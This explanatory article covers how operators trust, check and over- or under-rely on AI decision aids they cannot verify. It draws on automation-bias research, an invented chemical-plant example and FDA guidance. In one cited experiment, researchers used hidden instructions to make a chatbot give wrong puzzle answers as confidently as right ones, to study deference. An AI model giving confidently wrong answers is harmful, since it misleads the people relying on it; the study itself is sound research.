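# Working with AI recommendations that operators cannot verify: trust, workload, qualification and training

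## What operators can and cannot check

Pilots, control-room staff, doctors and military commanders increasingly work with software that recommends what to do next. The *operator* is the person who receives a recommendation and must act on it, reject it or pass it on. Much of this software now uses machine learning, so its behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules a programmer wrote. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can look the answer up or ask again, but in many decision-support settings, according to *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), operators effectively cannot verify a recommendation independently when they have to decide. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, met much the same difficulty with ordinary automation decades ago, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

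The control room of a hypothetical chemical plant has a diagnostic aid, an AI system that reads the plant's sensor data and recommends what to fix or adjust. The aid gives 40 recommendations in a 12-hour shift. Of these, 95% are correct, so on average two per shift are wrong, and nothing on the screen shows which ones. Errors are harder to find in some types of recommendation than in others.

| Type | Per shift | Correct | Wrong per shift (average) | What a check takes |
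|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 98% | 0.48 | 3 minutes against plant instruments |
| B | 12 | 93% | 0.84 | 20 minutes of specialist analysis |
| C | 4 | 83% | 0.68 | No check is possible before acting |

A type A recommendation might be that a level sensor on a tank has drifted, which the operator can check against a second sensor on the same tank. Type B might be that a heat exchanger is slowly clogging, which a process engineer can confirm from several days of temperature and flow data. Type C might be to cut the feed to a reactor at once because the reaction is starting to run away. By the time the temperature shows whether it is, it is too late to act.

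Types B and C make up 40% of the recommendations and about three quarters of the errors. These figures are assumed for the example and don't come from real aids. Anyone who runs a real aid should want to know whether its errors are concentrated in the same way, because the 95% average would hide it.

### Checking the answer and checking the reasoning

An *output check* tests a recommendation against evidence that does not come from the AI. A *reasoning check* tests whether the AI reached the recommendation by sound steps. The two are easy to confuse, and operators can sometimes do either one when they cannot do the other.

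A person can sometimes check an AI's output without checking its reasoning. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of deciding whether any route leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. The AI answers yes and draws a route. If the person traces it and it crosses no wall, the answer is right, however the AI found it. This counts as an output check because the walls do not come from the AI. Fok and Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick. For the maze, the work of checking grows only with the length of the route. If the route crosses a wall, however, another route may still exist. Type A recommendations can also be checked by their output, because the second level sensor settles whether they are right even if the operator cannot see how the model works.

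An example of the reverse case is a forecast of whether a defendant will commit another crime, made with a formula so simple that anyone can read its weights and redo the sum. Operators still cannot check whether the defendant will reoffend, because the outcome lies in the future and depends partly on things that no data set contains. Fok and Weld include recidivism prediction among the tasks where explanations show how the model reached its decision but don't let anyone verify that decision.

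So a reasoning check is a poor substitute for an output check, and Fok and Weld name two ways in which it misleads. The AI may be wrong for a perfectly credible reason, in which case the operator finds nothing to object to. Or it may be right for a bad reason, in which case the operator may throw out a correct answer, and even an operator who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch. (Whether the reasoning on the display is the reasoning the model actually used is a further problem.)

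People seem to distinguish between believing an answer and being able to prove it. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study of about 20 people, 88% of respondents believed the answer to one problem was correct, while 71% said they could prove it. The size of the gap means little because the sample was tiny and participants rated themselves, but on every problem, more respondents believed the answer than said they could prove it.

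### Four obstacles

An opaque model prevents operators from checking its reasoning, but not from checking its output. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy in the person looking, and the way machine learning works and the scale at which it runs. A purchasing contract can reduce some of the secrecy and a course can reduce some of the illiteracy, but neither helps when a model's own developers cannot follow how it works.

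Missing expertise can block both checks. Fok and Weld observe that even the maze requires someone who knows what a valid route is. In the invented plant, this is the main obstacle for type B, because the operator on shift has the data and usually the time but cannot do the analysis. In the problem-solving pilot, 64% of participants said they could solve the complex problems on their own and 59% said they could verify an answer to them. The pilot had few participants, so this is at most a hint that checking a hard answer often takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

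Operators cannot do the output check when evidence is missing, for example because nobody installed a sensor at the point in question or because the event that would settle the matter has not happened yet. Lack of time can prevent either check, and it can change a recommendation's type from one day to the next. If the plant must act on the heat exchanger within ten minutes, operators cannot use a 20-minute analysis, so a type B recommendation becomes type C on that occasion.

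Training removes only one of the four obstacles, missing expertise. It can ease a shortage of time, because practised operators check faster, but it can't extend a deadline. It does nothing about missing evidence, and with an opaque model it helps only with the part of the opacity that comes from operators' technical illiteracy. A course on neural networks therefore won't make type C checkable. For that, the plant has to change something physical, such as adding a sensor or slowing the process to give operators a few more minutes. Otherwise it has to decide in advance on a *fallback*, the action to take when nobody can check a recommendation or the aid is unavailable.

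The nearest published counterpart to these obstacles comes from research on human groups. Fok and Weld cite the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who asked when one member of a group can convince the rest of a correct answer. They listed four conditions:

- the group shares a language or a mathematical system;
- it has enough information to reach a solution;
- the members who could not solve the problem know enough to recognise the solution when they see it;
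- the member who has the answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Information, knowledge and time all reappear in the control room. The ability to demonstrate is roughly what an opaque model lacks.

### Trust and trustworthiness

An operator who cannot check an AI's recommendation relies on trust instead, but "trust" can mean two things. An engineer who tells a control room "you can trust this system" usually means that its answers are reliable. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, writing about nuclear control rooms, argues that engineers should call this *trustworthiness*, meaning how reliable the AI is at a given task, whatever anyone believes about it. For the user, trust is a state of mind, so a user can trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right. A survey in which operators say they trust the aid is therefore no evidence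 that it works, and a good test result is no evidence that operators will use it.

Whether a figure like 95% is trustworthy depends on the context. Bye contrasts AI engineers who talk about getting correct answers 94% of the time with nuclear process control, where people discuss failure rates of around one in a million.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is the standard account of the psychology. It defines *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. *Reliance* is a behaviour, what the operator does with the advice. Beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances permit. Workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in their own ability all affect these steps,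 so behaviour alone does not reveal how much operators trust the system. An operator may distrust a type C recommendation but follow it because they have nothing better to go on, or trust the aid on type A but ignore it because the second sensor is available.

*Trust calibration* is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capability and distrust when trust falls short of it. They also define resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole.

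The invented aid shows why specificity matters. Suppose an operator treats every recommendation as 95% likely to be right. That trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but it is slightly too low for type A and far too high for type C, where one recommendation in six is wrong. Reliability can also change over time. An aid that is reliable in steady running may be much less so during start-up, and an operator with good temporal specificity, in Lee and See's term, would trust it less then.

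Operators who cannot check a system's recommendations may still have other grounds for trusting it. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for, and whether this use falls within that). An operator who cannot follow the model's reasoning knows little about process and must rely on the track record, and trust with a single basis tends to be volatile.

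*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) notes, based on several studies, that well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good results. If the operator and the aid tend to fail on the same cases, calibration makes no difference, probably because an operator who correctly doubts the aid has no better answer. The National Academies report also relays an argument that relying on an AI that is worse than a person at some task can make sense if it frees the person for a more important one.

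### Names for what goes wrong

*Overreliance* is accepting wrong advice, such as letting one of the two bad recommendations through. *Underreliance* is rejecting correct advice. Any rejection is an *override*, and rejecting a correct recommendation is a *false override*. Lee and See describe real cases of both failures with older automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

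*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead to a *commission error*, in which the operator follows wrong advice, such as taking a healthy level sensor out of service because the aid identified it as faulty. It can also lead to an *omission error*, in which the operator misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, an operator who would once have spotted a failing pump during a routine look round the displays may skip that check because no recommendation has appeared. The aid's 95% figure does not measure omission errors, because it covers only the 40 recommendations the aid gave and not any it should have given but didn't.

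*Complacency* means checking an aid less than its error rate and the stakes call for, whether or not anything goes wrong. If errors fall independently, all 24 type A recommendations are correct in about 62% of shifts, so an operator who never looks at the second sensor will still accept no wrong type A recommendation in most shifts. An operator who acts on type C without checking is not complacent, because no check was available. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, so it is not simply laziness. Selecting operators by personality looks unpromising. Lee and See cite an experiment in which, under one condition, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53% of automation failures, compared with 19% for low scorers.

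Overreliance and underreliance can only be identified afterwards. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI, which turns out to be wrong. Judged by outcome, this was overreliance, but following the AI was plainly sensible. Fok and Weld would rather judge the strategy, by asking whether the operator deferred when the AI could be expected to do better. A plant needs both measures. It has to count the errors that got through, whoever was to blame, but it can only fairly judge an operator's handling of type C by strategy. This requires that someone has told the operator how accurate the aid is on that type.

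### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

Designers often respond to the checking problem by promising transparency, which also has two meanings. *Seeing into* an automated system means seeing its inner workings. *Seeing through* it, as Bye uses the phrase, means understanding its function and the grounds for its conclusion. Bye regards the inner workings of AI as a black box, but thinks that explaining the reasons behind a conclusion may be achievable.

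In the invented control room, seeing into the aid would mean displaying the numbers inside the model, which no operator could use. Seeing through it would mean displaying a line of text such as "level reading fell while inflow and outflow stayed equal", which the operator can check against the instruments. Seeing through a system can therefore support an output check, which is the more useful of the two checks when somebody has to decide about one recommendation now. Seeing into the system is more useful to the people who build and audit the model.

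The terminology is inconsistent and could seriously mislead a buyer. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, use "seeing-through" to mean nearly the opposite of what Bye means: automation that works so smoothly that the user never notices it. Their cautionary example is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing left it out of the pilots' transition training and the flight crew manual. On Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the sensor data were wrong, and the pilots fought a system they had no means of understanding. Bye's meaning is closer to what Skraaning and colleagues call attainable comprehension, in which operators get the means to build a simplified rationale for otherwise opaque automation.

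Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that more visibility is always better. Electronic stability control in cars works silently and saves lives, and a display of everything advanced automation does would almost certainly overload the people watching it. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency helped operators with the automation of individual components, but a further experiment, with automation that took over the steps of a procedure, did not replicate the benefit. A diagnostic aid is neither kind of automation, so a plant would have to test for itself whether transparency helps operators use one.

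### What automation leaves to people

This difficulty predates machine learning. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves people the tasks for which it prepares them least. In her account, designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as possible. Operators are left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support. They usually still have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

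Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms therefore have to do this monitoring, and someone has to notice when they fail. Checking the computer's decisions is a worse problem, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The plant installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to make sure it does the job properly. A computer that follows fully specified rules works faster than a person, takes more variables into account and applies more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should be trusted to check it.

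Taking over control is no easier. People who control a process by hand keep a mental picture of its state, and Bainbridge mentions operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. Someone who has only been monitoring does not have that picture when the alarm sounds, and may have lost some skill as well. Yet operators take over when something has already gone wrong, and they ought to be more skilled and less busy than average at that point. A plant also cannot save money by hiring unskilled monitors because, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point, they would not know what they were looking at or for.

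Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies, not an experiment, and it concerned computers running explicit rules. The task Bainbridge considered impossible is checking the computer's reasoning at machine speed. This is even harder with the invented aid, because a learned model has no written rules to trace. Operators can still check the aid's output, and three minutes with the instruments will catch most type A errors no matter how fast the model runs. Bainbridge's pessimism applies fully to type C errors, where the operator can only judge whether the advice looks acceptable.

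She proposed that when operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods, and at a pace, that they can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Few buyers of an AI aid will like giving up that efficiency. She also warned that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the greatest investment in training. If the invented aid improved from 95% to 99% correct, its operators would see a wrong recommendation about once every two and a half shifts instead of twice a shift, and would get less practice at recognising one.

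## How people act on advice they do not check

Unprepared people mostly follow an AI aid when it is wrong, including professionals working in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to give the product some credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

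*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of those mammograms. The three groups scored almost the same when the suggestion was right, so a manager who saw only those cases could not have told which readers would catch an error.

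Dratsch and colleagues made up the suggestions instead of using a real AI and set the error rate far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The high error rate inflates the number of mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily inflate the share of wrong suggestions that people follow, because readers who rarely see errors have less reason to be suspicious. Sánchez takes the study as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, not as an estimate of how often such advice misleads them in routine screening.

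*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites a randomised trial that found a smaller effect. Clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Compared with an unaided baseline, accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points.

Those are commission errors. Omission errors appeared when ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed they also looked at those cancers for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and its test set contained unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that people also treat the absence of a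 prompt as advice.

This behaviour may not be specific to advice from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people choose whether to consult a chatbot and whether to follow its answers. Their experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, used puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the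 tempting wrong answer to others, with equal confidence.

In the basic experiment, participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its incorrect ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

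The 79.8% figure overstates the harm. People working alone got more than half of their answers wrong, so many of those who followed the chatbot would probably have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. Overall, having the chatbot was also likely to help. If participants had used it in the same way whatever its error rate, it would have had to be right only about 36% of the time for them to match people without it.

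Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after each puzzle and found it was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. More confident participants were somewhat more often correct, but a supervisor could not rely on confidence to find the cases where an aid had misled someone.

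In one further experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. In another, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows the share of puzzles solved. The last two columns cover only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

| Condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
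| No time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| 30-second limit | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| No reward or feedback | 42% | 77% | 27% |
| Reward and feedback | 64% | 85% | 41% |

The time limit did not make participants consult the chatbot more often, and the evidence is mixed on whether it made them follow wrong answers more often. It more clearly reduced how often people who rejected a wrong answer went on to solve the puzzle. Across all the experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but failed 7.1% of the time. Under the time limit, these figures were 6.2% and 13.8%. Noticing that an aid is wrong is of limited use without time to work out the right answer, which is one reason for a control room to prepare its fallback in advance.

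Rewards and feedback raised the rejection of wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%, so participants still followed most of them. They improved people's unaided work even more. Across all participants, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points compared with no chatbot in the ordinary condition, and by about 19 points with rewards and feedback. The difference is rough because the unaided figures rest on a single puzzle per person. Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Immediate feedback would be hard to reproduce in a control room, because nobody can tell an operator within seconds whether a type C decision was correct.

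### From puzzles to professional work

Unlike professionals at work, the puzzle solvers had no training in the task and no responsibility for the result. Their chatbot was also wrong far more often than would be acceptable in any plant. Shaw, quoted in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" but not a complete account of how people use AI.

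Some of these differences should favour professionals. Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test, or who enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to follow wrong answers, and the most experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong advice than their less experienced colleagues. People who know the subject can probably compare the advice with their own judgement. But neither knowledge of the subject nor knowledge of AI fully protects them. Physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions.

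A plant cannot find out how its staff would behave by asking them. Stein describes simulator studies in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not.

The puzzles therefore seem a fair guide to the direction of the effect but a poor one to its size. With wrong advice, the lay participants did 14 points worse in the basic experiment and the clinicians in Stein's example did 11 points worse, but the tasks are so different that the similarity may be a coincidence. The puzzles also lasted only one session, whereas operators may use the same aid for years.

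### How checking can decline

An operator learns how reliable an aid is mainly by checking its recommendations. In the invented control room, someone who checks all 24 type A recommendations in a shift will find a wrong one about every second shift. Someone who checks only six per shift will find one about every eight shifts, and so will correct their trust in the aid less often. The shifts in which they find no errors look like a reason to check even less, although the aid is wrong as often as before.

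Operators can learn even less from following Type C advice. Suppose the aid recommends cutting the feed to a reactor and the operator does so. The temperature then stays under control whether or not the reaction was about to run away, so the operator cannot tell from the result whether the cut was needed.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated this process with 400 artificial agents over 100 rounds. In every round, each agent solves a task alone, accepts an AI's answer unchecked, or verifies the answer. The agents tend to choose whichever option looks most valuable. For accepting unchecked, the value is

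value of accepting = *τ* − *c* + *sπ*

where *τ* is trust (the score the agent expects from the AI, with 1 for a correct answer, ½ for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one), *c* is the cost of using the AI, *π* is the share of the agent's neighbours who accepted unchecked in the previous round, and *s* is how much the agent cares about that. The value of verifying is the score the agent expects after catching some of the errors, minus the costs of using the AI and of checking.

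In Biswas's model, an agent that verifies an answer records how good it really was, while an agent that accepts it unchecked records a weaker and more favorable impression. This difference is an assumption of the model, not a finding.

With a poor AI and hard tasks, agents that ignored their neighbours' habits verified 29% of the time. As *s*, the influence of those habits, rose from 0 to 0.6, verification fell to 0.2%, and the average score lost to unchecked errors rose from 0.30 to 0.52. Verification collapsed only when agents could see others skipping it and that made skipping more attractive. Learning from one another's experience of the AI did not have this effect. The decline was smooth, with no tipping point, which Biswas notes would make it harder to notice in a real workplace.

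In the simulation, agents initially verified only 4% of the time. Making checks easier raised this only to 12%, whereas making other agents' checks highly visible raised it to nearly 100%. Biswas did not fit the model to data on real people, so these percentages are not forecasts. The result is still a reason for a plant to test whether new operators copy how often their colleagues look at the second sensor.

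### What the Berlin experiments found

Experiments with people only partly support this picture. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained engineering students in Berlin to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, which the students could check by opening a few instrument readings. This was an output check, much like the one for type A. The experimenters told the students that the aid was not perfect and warned them to check every diagnosis.

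In the first of two experiments, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students using it, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. In a group of 14 working without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Before that fault, the aid had raised correct diagnoses to nearly 100%, compared with about 91% for students without it.

The students kept checking, though. Over the session they opened fewer of the readings that were merely useful, but still opened about 93% of the ones they needed to confirm a diagnosis. They skipped necessary steps mostly when checking was laborious. They completed 97.6% of these steps when a check took two readings and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two faults apart.

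Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. They spent no longer on each reading than when the aid had been right, a pattern Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". The students who caught the error slowed down.

The second experiment, with 88 students, tested the idea by stopping the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Eleven students accepted it, and five of those had opened all the necessary readings. Four of the five could not correctly report what they had just seen. For example, three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. So a plant that logs which instrument screens its operators open may record a complete check when no effective check took place.

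The second experiment also varied how long the aid worked before it failed. Among students who had not seen it fail before, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. This difference was not statistically significant, and it does not support the idea that a longer run of success makes people easier to mislead. Seeing an early failure mattered more. Of the 44 students who had seen one, 2 followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

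These sessions lasted hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work such effects develop over months and years. The experiments were therefore too short to establish whether operators eventually stop checking, but they show that attention can fail within a single day even while operators keep carrying out the checks.

### Decisions that take months

Most research on automation bias concerns decisions made in seconds or minutes. Stein gives the example of American Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003, who relied on automated threat classifications and fired on a British and a US Navy aircraft, killing three people. An expert reviewing a nuclear plant's safety case may have months, so lack of time would not seem to prevent them from checking an AI's advice.

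Stein thinks slow review has real advantages. Reviewers have time to reason for themselves, several layers of staff examine the same material, and each conclusion needs a written justification that others can challenge. But slowness also gives other problems time to develop, including *habituation*. After months of reliable output, reviewers may start to treat the absence of an AI warning as evidence that a document contains no problem. Long documents make this worse, because when nobody can absorb a submission in full, reviewers are strongly tempted to accept the AI's completeness check. Stein warns that a review aid that is 95% accurate may do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

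The other problem is diffused responsibility, in which each reviewer assumes somebody else has checked. Suppose three reviewers each catch half of the AI's errors when working alone. If they check independently, together they miss one error in eight. If each relaxes because two colleagues are also looking, and catches only one error in five, together they miss about half, no better than one careful reviewer. These figures are invented, but Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. In related research, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while having to comply with a procedure did not protect them in the same way.

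Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear regulation is limited, because regulators have hardly begun to use AI in this way. The argument about habituation extrapolates from faster work, and the Berlin results are a reason to be cautious about its details. The argument about diffused responsibility seems stronger, because it does not depend on how trust develops over time.

In the invented plant, this could happen with type B advice, which the operator and the process engineer may have several days to settle together. The operator may assume the engineer is doing the analysis, while the engineer assumes the operator would have called if anything looked odd.

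### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore advice that would have helped them. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4, an older language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians who had the model scored so far below the model alone. They may have prompted it badly, or they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be underreliance.

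A visible mistake is a common reason for rejecting an aid. Psychologists use the term *algorithm aversion* for avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even where using it would be the better choice. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the second Berlin experiment, describes two feedback loops in which correct advice slowly builds trust and a wrong diagnosis sharply reduces it. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure.

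In Berlin this distrust was mostly useful, because a check took only a few clicks and the students who had seen an early failure kept checking almost everything, even after their trust had partly recovered. Distrust of type C advice cannot lead to more checking, so it is likely to lead to overrides instead. An operator who is angry about one bad call and rejects all type C advice for a shift avoids 0.68 errors on average but makes 3.32 false overrides, nearly five for every error avoided. Whether this does more harm than good depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Trust might also never recover. If the Berlin figure applied, recovery would take 20 correct type C recommendations, or about six shifts, and the aid would make about four more type C errors in that time.

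But seeing errors does not always make people less willing to take advice. When Shaw and Nave told participants after each puzzle whether their answer had been right, participants rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers and accepted slightly more of its right ones, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. These participants could work out some of the answers for themselves, which probably helped them to be selective. The time limit may have made participants less likely to accept good advice. Those who consulted the chatbot adopted its right answers 67% of the time under the limit and 80% without it, although some may have run out of time.

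Operators can also gradually learn to neglect an aid that is seldom useful, even without a single memorable failure. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. The test did not measure whether clinicians ignored the alerts. But a clinician who did ignore them would have been right about seven times in eight, and would have had little reason to change until a real case went badly.

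The invented aid is much more accurate than that, but accurate advice is not always useful. A message that a sensor has drifted may be correct, but operators may have noticed the drift an hour ago. If most of the 24 type A recommendations in a shift are like this, operators may stop reading the list carefully, even though an urgent type C recommendation would appear in the same list. This problem would not show in the 95% figure, which counts a correct recommendation as a success whether or not anyone needed it.

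## Sorting recommendations by how they can be checked

Before the aid goes into service, a plant should decide how to check each type of recommendation, because an operator has no time to work this out during an alarm. Someone who knows the process has to answer five questions for each type. For the invented plant, the answers might look like this.

| Question | A: a level sensor has drifted | B: a heat exchanger is clogging | C: cut the reactor feed now |
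|---|---|---|---|
| What would show it is wrong? | The second sensor on the tank agrees with the first | Several days of data show steady heat transfer | The temperature levels off without a cut |
| Is that evidence independent of the AI? | Yes, if read at the instrument | Yes, if the engineer uses raw data | Yes |
| Who can read it? | The operator | A process engineer | The operator |
| How long does that take? | 3 minutes | 20 minutes | Longer than the operator has |
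| How long does the operator have? | Usually hours | Usually days | A minute or two |

Using the table means looking for evidence against the recommendation, because evidence in its favour is often there whether or not the aid is right. For example, a product can leave a heat exchanger too hot because the exchanger is clogged or because there is too little cooling water. If the aid diagnoses a clogged exchanger, an engineer who looks only at the product temperature will find that it fits the diagnosis in both cases.

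Evidence can also look independent when it isn't. The aid's own software may have corrected the number on the operator's screen. Or both level sensors may connect to the tank through the same pipe, so that one deposit makes both show the same wrong level. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and Bye asks whether AI will introduce new ones that nobody has thought of yet.

A recommendation counts as type C if checking it takes longer than the operator has, so its type can also depend on who is on shift. If a plant has no process engineer at night, recommendations that would be type B during the day either can wait until morning or are effectively type C.

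### The FDA's test for clinicians

American regulators apply a similar test to medical software. US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The fourth is that the software is intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the conditions in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, identify the input data, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or corrupted data. The FDA regulates software that fails the test as a device rather than banning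 it.

A program can fail the fourth condition solely because there is too little time to check its recommendation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) records examples that agency staff gave at a town hall in March. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can meet the condition, but the same program fails if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

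The FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time for a review. It also says that urgency increases automation bias, citing one 2004 conference paper. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments gave only mixed support for that claim, but the FDA's conclusion holds without it, because people without time cannot review a recommendation whether or not they are biased. A more practical problem is that the FDA has not defined "time-critical", as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A plant can avoid this problem by comparing two durations, as in the last two rows of the table.

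Checking a recommendation takes enough information as well as enough time. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and the clinician has the time and training to assess the studies behind it. The software still fails, for three reasons. The developer does not adequately disclose which information the software takes from the patient's record. Clinicians get no details about the patients in the data, such as breast density or ethnicity, to help them judge whether the results apply to their own patients. And nothing shows which variables most influenced the recommendation.

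The FDA's test covers two kinds of review that a control room should treat separately. One is an output check, such as comparing a patient's laboratory results with a published treatment guideline. The other is reading about the software's training data and most influential variables, which helps a doctor judge how far to trust the software in general but may not show whether it is wrong about a particular patient. A plant that borrowed the FDA's list would therefore still need to ask how operators could tell that a recommendation is wrong.

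### When a check is worth making

Even a possible check may cost more than it saves. A check pays when

probability of error × chance that the check finds the error × loss avoided > cost of the check.

The loss avoided is the cost of acting on the error minus the cost of putting things right once someone has caught it.

Type A recommendations are wrong 2% of the time. Suppose a check finds 90% of those errors and takes three minutes of the operator's time, which costs €5. If catching an error avoids a €1,000 loss, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × €1,000 = €18 on average, so the operator should make it. If the loss is only €200, the check is worth €3.60 and the operator should skip it. The break-even loss is about €280. The plant can do this calculation in advance and give operators a list of the equipment for which they must check type A advice.

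For type B, with the same 90% and an engineer's analysis that costs €50, the break-even loss is about €800. The check costs ten times as much as for type A, but the break-even loss is only about three times as high because type B advice is wrong more often. Whether a shift has time for all the checks that are worth their cost depends on staffing.

An operator may also misread the second sensor and reject a correct recommendation. Suppose this happens in 1% of checks on correct advice and each false override costs €400. The average cost is 0.98 × 0.01 × €400 = €3.92 per check, which raises the break-even loss for type A from about €280 to about €500. For losses between those two amounts, these mistakes make checking worse than not checking.

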